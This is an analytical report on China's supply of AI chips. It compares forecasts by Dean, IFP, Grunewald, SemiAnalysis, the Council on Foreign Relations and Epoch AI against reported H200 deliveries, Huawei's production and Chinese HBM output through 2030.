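In the scenario, China has about 3 million H100e in mid-2026, or 12% of the world total. About 60% of this comes from legal purchases of American chips such as the H20, 20% from smuggling and 20% from Huawei and other Chinese makers, whose chips are about three years behind. Export controls keep China's share small, but it holds steady because China has several ways around them. The Chinese government then makes up for part of the shortage by concentrating chips in a single national project.

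Within days of the forecast's publication, the H20 ban removed the largest of its three sources. Dean's forecast total was still close to ChinaTalk's later count of 2.84 million H100e, but only if that count includes chips rented abroad. Of the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk placed inside China, 25% were legal imports, 25% were smuggled and 50% were Chinese chips. Dean had expected too much from legal trade and too little from Huawei, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

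The forecast for the rest of the world was too low. At Dean's growth rate, the stock would have reached about 28 million H100e by mid-2026. Estimates based on Epoch AI's data are 40 to 44 million for that date. China's share therefore fell below 12% even though its total was about as large as Dean expected.

### The Institute for Progress model of the B30A

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that also produced the later forecast of China's total stock, published its model in October 2025, while the B30A decision was still pending. The model compares how much new compute the United States and China would each obtain in 2026, excluding existing stocks and rented chips.

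A slower chip would not have protected the US lead, in IFP's view, because buyers can simply use two B30As in place of each B300. IFP expected the B30A to cost about $22,500, against $53,000 for a B300. To match a B300 cluster in speed and memory bandwidth, a buyer would pay 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for the network and 0.8 times as much for energy. IFP weighted these by their usual shares of a cluster's cost:

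0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24.

The cluster would cost about a quarter more (IFP rounds this to 20%), and government subsidies could easily cover the difference. In this case, a twofold gap in chip quality hardly affects total compute.

The model starts from American production of 6.89 million B300e in 2026. To get this figure, IFP first estimated Nvidia's production at 4.34 million, assuming that the stock of its chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year. It then divided by 63%, Nvidia's share of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need. For China, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production, 62,000 and 160,000 B300e, and added 50% for other Chinese makers, which gives 167,000.

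IFP assumed that American buyers get 75% of the US-designed chips that do not go to China, and partner countries the rest. The US advantage is then

0.75 × US-designed chips sold outside China ÷ (Chinese production + US-designed chips that reach China).

With no exports and no smuggling, this is 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31.

Each scenario with sales or smuggling has two versions. If supply is elastic, factories make extra chips for China and other buyers get as many as before. If supply is inelastic, each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

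| Scenario | Chips that reach China | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | none | 31× | 31× |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% of US production | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| Aggressive sales | 45% of all US makers' planned production | 1.6× | China ahead by 1.1× |

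The smuggling figure is the rate for 2024 that follows from the CNAS estimate of smuggled chips. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. For the 45%, IFP looked to the makers of chipmaking tools, several of which earned well over 40% of their revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of further restrictions. The aggressive scenario requires Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their own chips, to sell them to China or build large data centres there. (IFP's description of the elastic version gives 31% of planned production, but its result of 1.6 follows only from 45%. The 31% is China's share of the enlarged total.)

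The 31-fold advantage is the least reliable number in the table because it is calculated by dividing by China's very small chip supply without exports. If Chinese factories made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the advantage without exports would fall to about 15-fold. In the conservative sales scenario, it would fall only from 4.0 to 3.5, since most of China's new chips would be American. IFP's conclusion that B30A sales would remove most of the US advantage would therefore hold even with a large error in its estimate of Huawei's production, but the size of the drop would change substantially.

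The scenarios with sales also depend on Beijing allowing the imports. IFP expected Chinese import restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink, because China could not meet its own demand with domestic chips and would not want to fall further behind. That expectation was soon tested with the H200, though never with the B30A.

### Grunewald's simulation

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chip policy, published a forecast in early 2026, after the H200 decision. Like Zakaria's forecast for ChinaTalk, it used a Monte Carlo simulation. The median was 320,000 B300e of new chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald estimated that the median amount could train about six models on the scale of Grok 4 at once. That is about 53,000 B300e per model, enough to train each one in about ten weeks at 40% utilisation.

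The simulation has four sources of chips:

- **Legal H200 imports.** Grunewald gave a 70% chance that these would reach the cap in the US rule, which came to roughly 900,000 chips, or about 240,000 B300e.
- **Huawei's chips made in China.** Grunewald judged that Chinese factories could make plenty of processor dies but lacked the HBM to turn them all into finished chips, and expected strong growth only in 2027 and 2028.
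- **Smuggled Nvidia chips.**
- **Huawei chips made abroad.** These are Ascends that foreign factories produce illegally for front companies.

Rented chips do not count, because the user does not own them. Including them would have changed the result a great deal, since a single cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Southeast Asia was due to reach about 250,000 B300e in summer 2026.

Grunewald summarised the result as about 60% H200s, 25% domestic Ascends and 15% everything else, which would be 192,000, 80,000 and 48,000 of the 320,000 B300e total. The medians of the separate sources don't match these shares. Imports reach the cap in 70% of the runs, so their median should be at or near 240,000, which is 75% of the total. The medians of the other three sources add up to only about 62,000, about half of the 128,000 that the shares imply. All four medians add up to about 300,000, not 320,000.

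This is not necessarily a mistake, because medians do not add up the way averages do. Half of the runs fall above the median and half below. Suppose a country has three independent sources of chips, and each provides 10,000 chips with a probability of two thirds and 100,000 with a probability of one third. Each source has a median of 10,000, so the medians add up to 30,000. But the chance that all three provide only 10,000 is (2/3)³ ≈ 30%. Usually at least one provides 100,000, and the median of the total is 120,000.

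The forecasts for smuggling and secret production abroad are probably skewed toward high values. Both amounts are most likely modest but could be several times larger, and a few very high results raise the average without moving the median. The forecast for H200 imports is skewed toward low values, because the cap limits imports and anything that goes wrong reduces them, so its average is below its median.

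The stated shares look like averages. If imports came to half the cap, on average, in the 30% of runs that fell short, their overall average would be

0.7 × 240,000 + 0.3 × 120,000 = 204,000.

This would be 60% of the average total only if the other three sources together averaged 136,000, more than twice the sum of their medians. That is possible if their distributions have long upper tails.

### How many H200s arrived

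The United States approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, almost exactly Grunewald's cap. The figure comes from export records for December 2025 to May 2026, which a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licences covered both Nvidia and AMD chips and that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped".

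Deliveries were far smaller. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 26, or under $890 million, by the figures in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). In the following quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

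In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report from November, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips and had left them out of its forecast.

Dividing these sales by a price per chip gives a rough number of chips. IFP gives a market price of $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200 in 2025, and Nvidia presumably charges less than resellers do. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. The previous quarter's sales add at most 36,000. A reasonable estimate for the whole year is therefore about 100,000 chips, or fewer if the revenue includes servers or other equipment.

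Not all of these chips are on the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites a source who said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Five such companies would have about 50,000. Intermediaries brought in small extra quantities.

The same report cites two people who put the stock in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s. That figure is very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $15 billion, more than four times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China by late October. Nearly all of them would also have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in July. Perhaps the sources meant chips that companies had ordered or had permission to store there, or perhaps Nvidia recorded some of the sales under other countries.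 Nvidia's figure deserves more weight, because the company could face legal trouble for misleading investors and the two sources are anonymous.

### The forecast with actual deliveries

Recalculating Grunewald's forecast with the different counts of H200s in place of the cap requires an assumption about the other three sources. Their medians add up to 62,000 B300e, which is probably too low for their combined total, for the reason shown in the three-source example. One could instead use the 128,000 implied by Grunewald's stated shares.

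| H200s counted | Number of chips | B300e | Total with 62,000 from other sources | Total with 128,000 from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 62,000 | 128,000 |
| On the mainland | 50,000 | 13,000 | 75,000 | 141,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia | 100,000 | 26,000 | 88,000 | 154,000 |
| On the mainland and reportedly in Hong Kong | 650,000 | 172,000 | 234,000 | 300,000 |

Based on Nvidia's sales, the total is at or below the bottom of Grunewald's 90% range. If the stock in Hong Kong is real and Chinese companies own it, the total is fairly close to the median. In that case, the chips would also be an unusually literal hardware overhang. The 600,000 H200s could carry out about 18 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at the same time, and their owners would need only an import permit or a data centre in Hong Kong to use them.

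Grunewald predicted Washington's actions correctly but not Beijing's. An outcome with a 30% chance is not very surprising, so this error alone does not discredit the forecast. But the size of the error suggests that the simulation underestimated the chance that China would refuse the chips, even though Chinese regulators had barred the H20 only a few months earlier.

Huawei may have made up much of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates the company's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, or about 232,000 B300e, almost three times the 80,000 B300e that Grunewald's shares imply. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and counting 100,000 H200s, China's new chips total about 306,000 B300e. The forecast would then be nearly right about the total but wrong about where the chips came from, much as Dean's was.

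IFP's model gives a similar estimate of the exports' potential effect. If all 879,000 licensed chips had been H200s and had reached China, with elastic supply, the US advantage in new compute would have been about 13-fold instead of 31-fold. With 100,000 H200s, it would have been about 27-fold. Using Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, with IFP's addition for other Chinese makers, lowers the 27-fold advantage to about 14-fold, so Huawei's production mattered about as much in 2026 as the whole H200 decision could have.

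Besides H200s and smuggled chips, Chinese companies can buy weaker American graphics cards that comply with the export rules. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. None of the three forecasts allowed for an order of this kind.

### Whether sales to China take chips from American buyers

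IFP's main economic argument against sales is that chips for China use the same scarce inputs as chips for everyone else. TSMC's advanced production lines, its packaging and the world's supply of HBM limit how many AI chips companies can make. When these inputs are fully booked, a weaker chip for China displaces a stronger one for an American data centre.

Memory shows how costly this could be in the case of the H200. An H200 uses 141 GB of HBM and a B300 uses 288 GB. The memory in 879,000 H200s would therefore be enough for

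879,000 × 141 ÷ 288 ≈ 430,000 B300s.

China would gain 232,000 B300e, while other buyers would lose 430,000. The H200 is an older design that does less arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory, so each exported H200 takes more compute from other buyers than it gives China. The loss of 430,000 is an upper limit, because the two chips use different kinds of memory stack and a factory would need to plan the switch well in advance. The loss would also be smaller if something other than memory limited B300 production. For inference, where memory matters more than arithmetic, China's gain would be larger than 232,000 B300e.

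The argument depends on supply being tight, as it was in 2026. In August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" than the company was forecasting. The January rule tried to address this by requiring assurances about US supply. Such assurances are hard to check because nobody can observe what the factories would have produced instead.

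Another objection concerns security. The House committee's report highlighted four Chinese buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

### Whether sales slow Huawei

Nvidia, which lobbied for the H200 decision for months, argues that every chip it sells in China replaces one that Huawei would have sold. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, Huawei earns less money to invest, and Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of improving Huawei's. A ban would give Huawei a protected home market from which it could later compete with American companies abroad.

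IFP replies that this misreads both supply and demand. Huawei cannot make enough chips to satisfy Chinese customers, because export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking tools, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. The Chinese government will also create demand for Huawei whatever the United States does, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. IFP would rather slow Huawei directly, by blocking more of the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon and by checking more carefully who buys HBM.

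Events in 2026 bear out the point about demand. Beijing held back the H200s while its own companies were short of computing power, and told them to use Chinese chips for inference. By late October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price of a year earlier. A government that accepts such prices is clearly willing to pay for a home market for its chipmakers. (It also means that IFP was wrong to expect the import restrictions to fade quickly. Its two claims, that Beijing would protect Huawei at almost any cost and that it would soon let Nvidia back in, never fitted together well.)

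On supply, IFP's case is strong for 2026 but weaker for later years. If a memory shortage limits Huawei's output in 2026, losing some customers to Nvidia would not reduce it. Over several years, though, profits and expected demand affect how many factories Chinese companies build, so Nvidia's argument is stronger. Its argument is also stronger over that period for software, since a laboratory that can buy H200s for its main training runs has less reason to help Huawei improve CANN.

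Nvidia's argument therefore holds only if sales are large and sustained. The roughly 100,000 chips of 2026 were too few to take much business from Huawei, and Beijing reserved them for training, for which Chinese laboratories find Huawei's chips least adequate. Under those terms, the sales relieve China's most serious shortage and leave the inference market to Huawei, nearly the opposite of what Nvidia says they would achieve.

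## Forecasts of Huawei's chip production to 2030

If Beijing keeps most American chips out, China's supply will depend mainly on how many chips Huawei can make. The research firm SemiAnalysis, the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank) and Epoch AI all forecast that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia in total compute, measured as the number of chips each company makes in a year multiplied by their speed.

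### From wafers to finished chips

Factories print processor circuits on round silicon wafers and cut the wafers into rectangular dies. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies next to stacks of memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 have two processor dies each, so

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

The packaging yield is the share of chips that survive assembly. Multiplying the number of finished chips by the speed per chip gives total compute. The scarcest part limits how many chips a company can make, so one with dies for 5 million chips but memory for 300,000 can make at most 300,000.

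The number of working dies per wafer depends heavily on their size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. With the same density of defects, a die of area A works with a probability of

0.7^(A ÷ 137),

which is 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 950. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. It would therefore provide about 14 working dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller. Real yields may differ, but this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends mostly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

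SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones to print the finest patterns in several passes, which costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the B300.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make for other reasons. The manufacturer thins ordinary memory dies, makes vertical copper connections through them and stacks eight or twelve together. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 95% chance of success, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54% of twelve-layer ones.

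### SemiAnalysis and the memory limit

In the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Many of these chips used dies made by TSMC, and Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million such dies in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out by mid-2026, but they did not think that would matter much, because by then SMIC could make enough dies with a small share of its advanced production lines.

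They identified memory as the real limit. Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the US memory controls on December 2, 2024 and the date when companies had to comply. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks:

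2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips,

or perhaps as many as 300,000. With enough memory, they calculated, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

Five million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100-equivalents (H100e), or 17% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The memory shortage therefore prevents Huawei from making most of the chips it otherwise could, but even without the shortage, Huawei would still produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

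### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, took a simpler approach. Instead of calculating what the supply of memory allows, he assumed two sets of production figures for Huawei and compared each with Nvidia's. The aggressive figures are twice the median ones:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
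| Huawei chips, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, aggressive | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though it increases the number of chips it makes faster than Nvidia does. In the aggressive case, the total computing power of Huawei's chips rises from about 0.6 million H100e in 2025 to 2 million in 2027. This is slower than the growth in the number of chips because the slower 950 replaces the 910C. The published shares imply that Nvidia's total rises about eightfold over the same period, mostly because each new generation of its chips is much faster than the last. Even if Huawei made 80 million chips in 2027, a hundred times the aggressive figure for 2025, they would provide only about 40% of Nvidia's computing power.

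McGuire's aggressive case assumes 800,000 chips in 2025. That nearly matches the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier, and Epoch AI also uses 800,000. McGuire describes his figure as double the highest public estimates, but it was the best estimate available. His figures for later years leave more room for error.

McGuire wrote the analysis to oppose the sale of H200s to China, but his main simplifications do not seem to favour that conclusion. He used advertised speeds, although he cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. He also left out other chip designers. By his estimates, Google's 2025 chips added 34% to Nvidia's compute, while the 300,000 chips that the Chinese company Cambricon hoped to sell the next year would add about 12% to Huawei's.

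### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, more than SemiAnalysis thought possible without new foreign memory. The estimate adds up four groups of chips that use different memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
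| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The stockpile calculation shows how such an estimate works. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of those ended up in working chips, which leaves 8.3 million usable stacks. Huawei had already made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

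8.3 million − 1.2 million − 4.9 million ≈ 2.2 million stacks,

enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory that reached Huawei in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which need no HBM. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT, and Huawei sells it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues, who dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, seem to have underestimated how useful such chips are when another chip handles decode.

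Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast, but this is partly a coincidence. SemiAnalysis counted 910Cs, which have eight stacks of HBM each, while Epoch AI counts 950DTs with 96 GB of memory in four stacks. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips therefore contain 960,000 stacks, under half of the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT, although other Chinese chipmakers get some of CXMT's output.

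Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100e, about 25 times Huawei's total. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

The forecasts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the stockpile and for how many wafers CXMT turns into HBM, and McGuire cites SemiAnalysis on the memory shortage. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, Epoch AI is probably wrong in the same direction.

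### Production with Chinese memory alone

The foreign stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with nothing but Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute for each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.

Nvidia's output is almost 200 times Huawei's if only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM are counted, and 25 times if all its chips are counted. Both figures use the same year and the same Nvidia production. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are worth about 120,000 H100e. The other 760,000 H100e in Huawei's total come from chips with ordinary, stockpiled or smuggled memory.

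By 2028, the gap in usable memory shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times:

11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Huawei would then make just under 1 million H100e a year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The Huawei figure leaves out smuggled memory and any successor to the 950PR, so it is not a forecast of the company's total production in 2028.

The memory figures are based on an estimate by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect CXMT to go from using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets the entire output of XMC, a memory maker with a tenth of CXMT's production.

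When production grows this fast, a year-end rate overstates how many chips can be finished that year. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If monthly production rises in a straight line from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers during 2026, the average over those twelve months is about 9,000. Epoch AI calculates that correcting for both the delay and the use of year-end figures lowers the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would suggest.

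CXMT also has little commercial reason to move quickly into HBM. The company is the world's fourth-largest producer of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks. But about 99% of its revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory, which currently has higher profit margins than HBM because of a worldwide shortage. Wang and colleagues include government pressure in their forecast because CXMT would otherwise have good reason to use most of its wafers for more profitable products.

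### Huawei's chip roadmap

Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows partly because its chips improve. Its Rubin generation reaches about 35 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 13.5 for the B300. Nvidia may also put less memory on later chips to save scarce HBM.

Huawei plans to put more memory on each chip. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese summary of a broker's note, gives the chip's speed as 2 PFLOPS at FP8. The same 288 GB would be enough for three 96 GB 950DTs, with a combined 3 PFLOPS and 12 TB/s.

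As long as memory limits production, switching to the 960DT would lower Huawei's total compute by about a third. Huawei may accept that loss because fewer, more powerful chips are easier to connect and program. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could instead pair less memory with each processor, but this would use more of SMIC's wafers and might shift the shortage to processor dies.

Huawei originally planned to double performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make defects more expensive, since one failure can ruin a package of otherwise working parts.

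Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that the company now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Much of the extra gain comes from designing the chips for less precise number formats, which raises the advertised speed more than the speed of 8-bit or 16-bit work. The earlier date could also narrow the 17.5-fold gap in chip speed that Epoch AI projects for 2027, which is based on Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's 950. If Huawei delivers the 960 early that year at the 4-bit speed it originally planned, the gap would be about 9-fold.

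### Smuggled memory and other alternatives

To test its forecast, Epoch AI supposes that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Smuggling that much is not realistic, because it would be about 40% of world production. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, which would be 11 times Huawei's domestic supply.

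The price has also risen far above $15 per gigabyte. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information that quotes a Shenzhen broker. The broker said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 GB, that is about $167 or $111 per gigabyte. At those prices, Epoch AI's scenario would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion.

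The investigation also describes how some of the memory gets into China. The rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends on its processor. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data centre, and foreign packaging firms attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder to remove the memory, and many stacks crack or warp. The Information relied on anonymous dealers and could not establish how much memory arrives this way, but the method looks much too laborious to supply tens of millions of stacks a year.

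Huawei could avoid the HBM shortage by making more chips with ordinary memory, like the 950PR. Their number would then depend on SMIC's output. Such chips have low bandwidth, which limits them mainly to prefill and other arithmetic-heavy work. Huawei's published roadmap to 2029 includes no further chips of this kind, but the company could change it if HBM stays scarce. New methods might also make inference less dependent on bandwidth, though they would help Nvidia too, which is also short of HBM.

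Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. With Chinese HBM alone, it would ship the bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. Nvidia would ship 71 times as much bandwidth in 2026 and 32 times as much in 2028, compared with 200 and 100 times as much arithmetic. H100e totals therefore overstate Huawei's disadvantage in inference, although the bandwidth gap is still very large.

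Epoch AI's most optimistic case, based on memory production, supposes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times the number used for HBM at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls the calculation rough because Huawei has published no specifications for the chip, so its speed and memory have to be guessed. The number of wafers is also optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a projection of 1.41 million a month by 2030, which would give about 8 to 13 million H100e by the same calculation.

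### Stacked logic

Huawei's long-term plan is to make chips faster by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. SMIC's transistors stay the same size, but two layers of them fit into the area of one. Signals can also take short vertical connections instead of long wires across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei aims to use LogicFolding to match the transistor density of TSMC's most advanced planned process by 2031.

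The layers have to exchange data so quickly that solder connections like those in HBM are too sparse. Manufacturers instead join copper pads directly, a method called hybrid bonding. China has a large packaging industry, its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. The controls do cover some of the tools for making and filling the vertical connections that Huawei will need for stacks of three or more layers.

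Huawei is using the technique in phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher peak speed. Epoch AI points out that the power savings and speed gain apply at different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. At the defect density in the phone-chip example, both dies would work in 49% of two-die phone stacks, but in under 2% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, although a failed bond would then destroy two good dies. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

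Huawei plans to release its first Ascend chip with stacked logic, the 990, in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack processor dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, with each layer about twice as dense as SMIC's. Stacking would increase Nvidia's density advantage from two times to almost four until Huawei also stacks its dies. If stacking works on large chips, it could improve Huawei's position in the 2030s, but it will add almost nothing to the company's production before then.

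### Fast growth and a lasting gap

Huawei's production can grow several-fold without getting much closer to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is growing too. In Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM rises about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's output rises a little more than fourfold. Nvidia goes from making 200 times as much as Huawei to 100 times as much, but the gap between them grows from 23 million to almost 100 million H100e a year. If both companies kept growing at these rates after 2028, Huawei would need about 14 more years to catch up.

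Even in the optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. If Nvidia's output kept growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, it would reach about 435 million, 24 to 36 times Huawei's. So Huawei would still be about as far behind as it is now, or somewhat further.

One can also express the gap as a delay. At Nvidia's growth rate, a 25-fold difference corresponds to

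ln 25 ÷ ln 2.1 ≈ 4.3 years,

which agrees with Somala and Bye, who expect Huawei to stay about four years behind in both chip speed and total output until 2030.

The ratio matters most for how much inference each country can run, but the absolute amount of computing power matters more for a single training run, and Huawei's output is already substantial. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 200 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026 could complete almost three training runs of that size in three months, if the larger clusters lost no efficiency and the chips were used for nothing else.

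### Memory supply in late 2026

CXMT is making progress with HBM3E, but its yields are still low. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that as few as 20% of its chips were usable (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. At a 25% yield, CXMT gets about a third as much usable memory from the same number of dies as it would at 70%. One of the Reuters sources expected limited production to begin by the end of the year and said the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

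In December, 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, reported an analysis that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E with a yield of 40%. If so, each wafer provides about 60% more usable memory than at 25%. The two estimates come from different sources and may define yield differently, so they do not prove that CXMT improved that much in six weeks.

Huawei will also have to share the supply of HBM. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*.

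Other reports cast doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it sells under its own brand. According to the broker's note that 中财网 summarises, large deliveries of the 950DT will come at the end of 2026 or early 2027 because of limited production capacity, not weak demand. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall from 880,000 to about 720,000 H100e, and Nvidia's lead would grow from about 25-fold to 32-fold.

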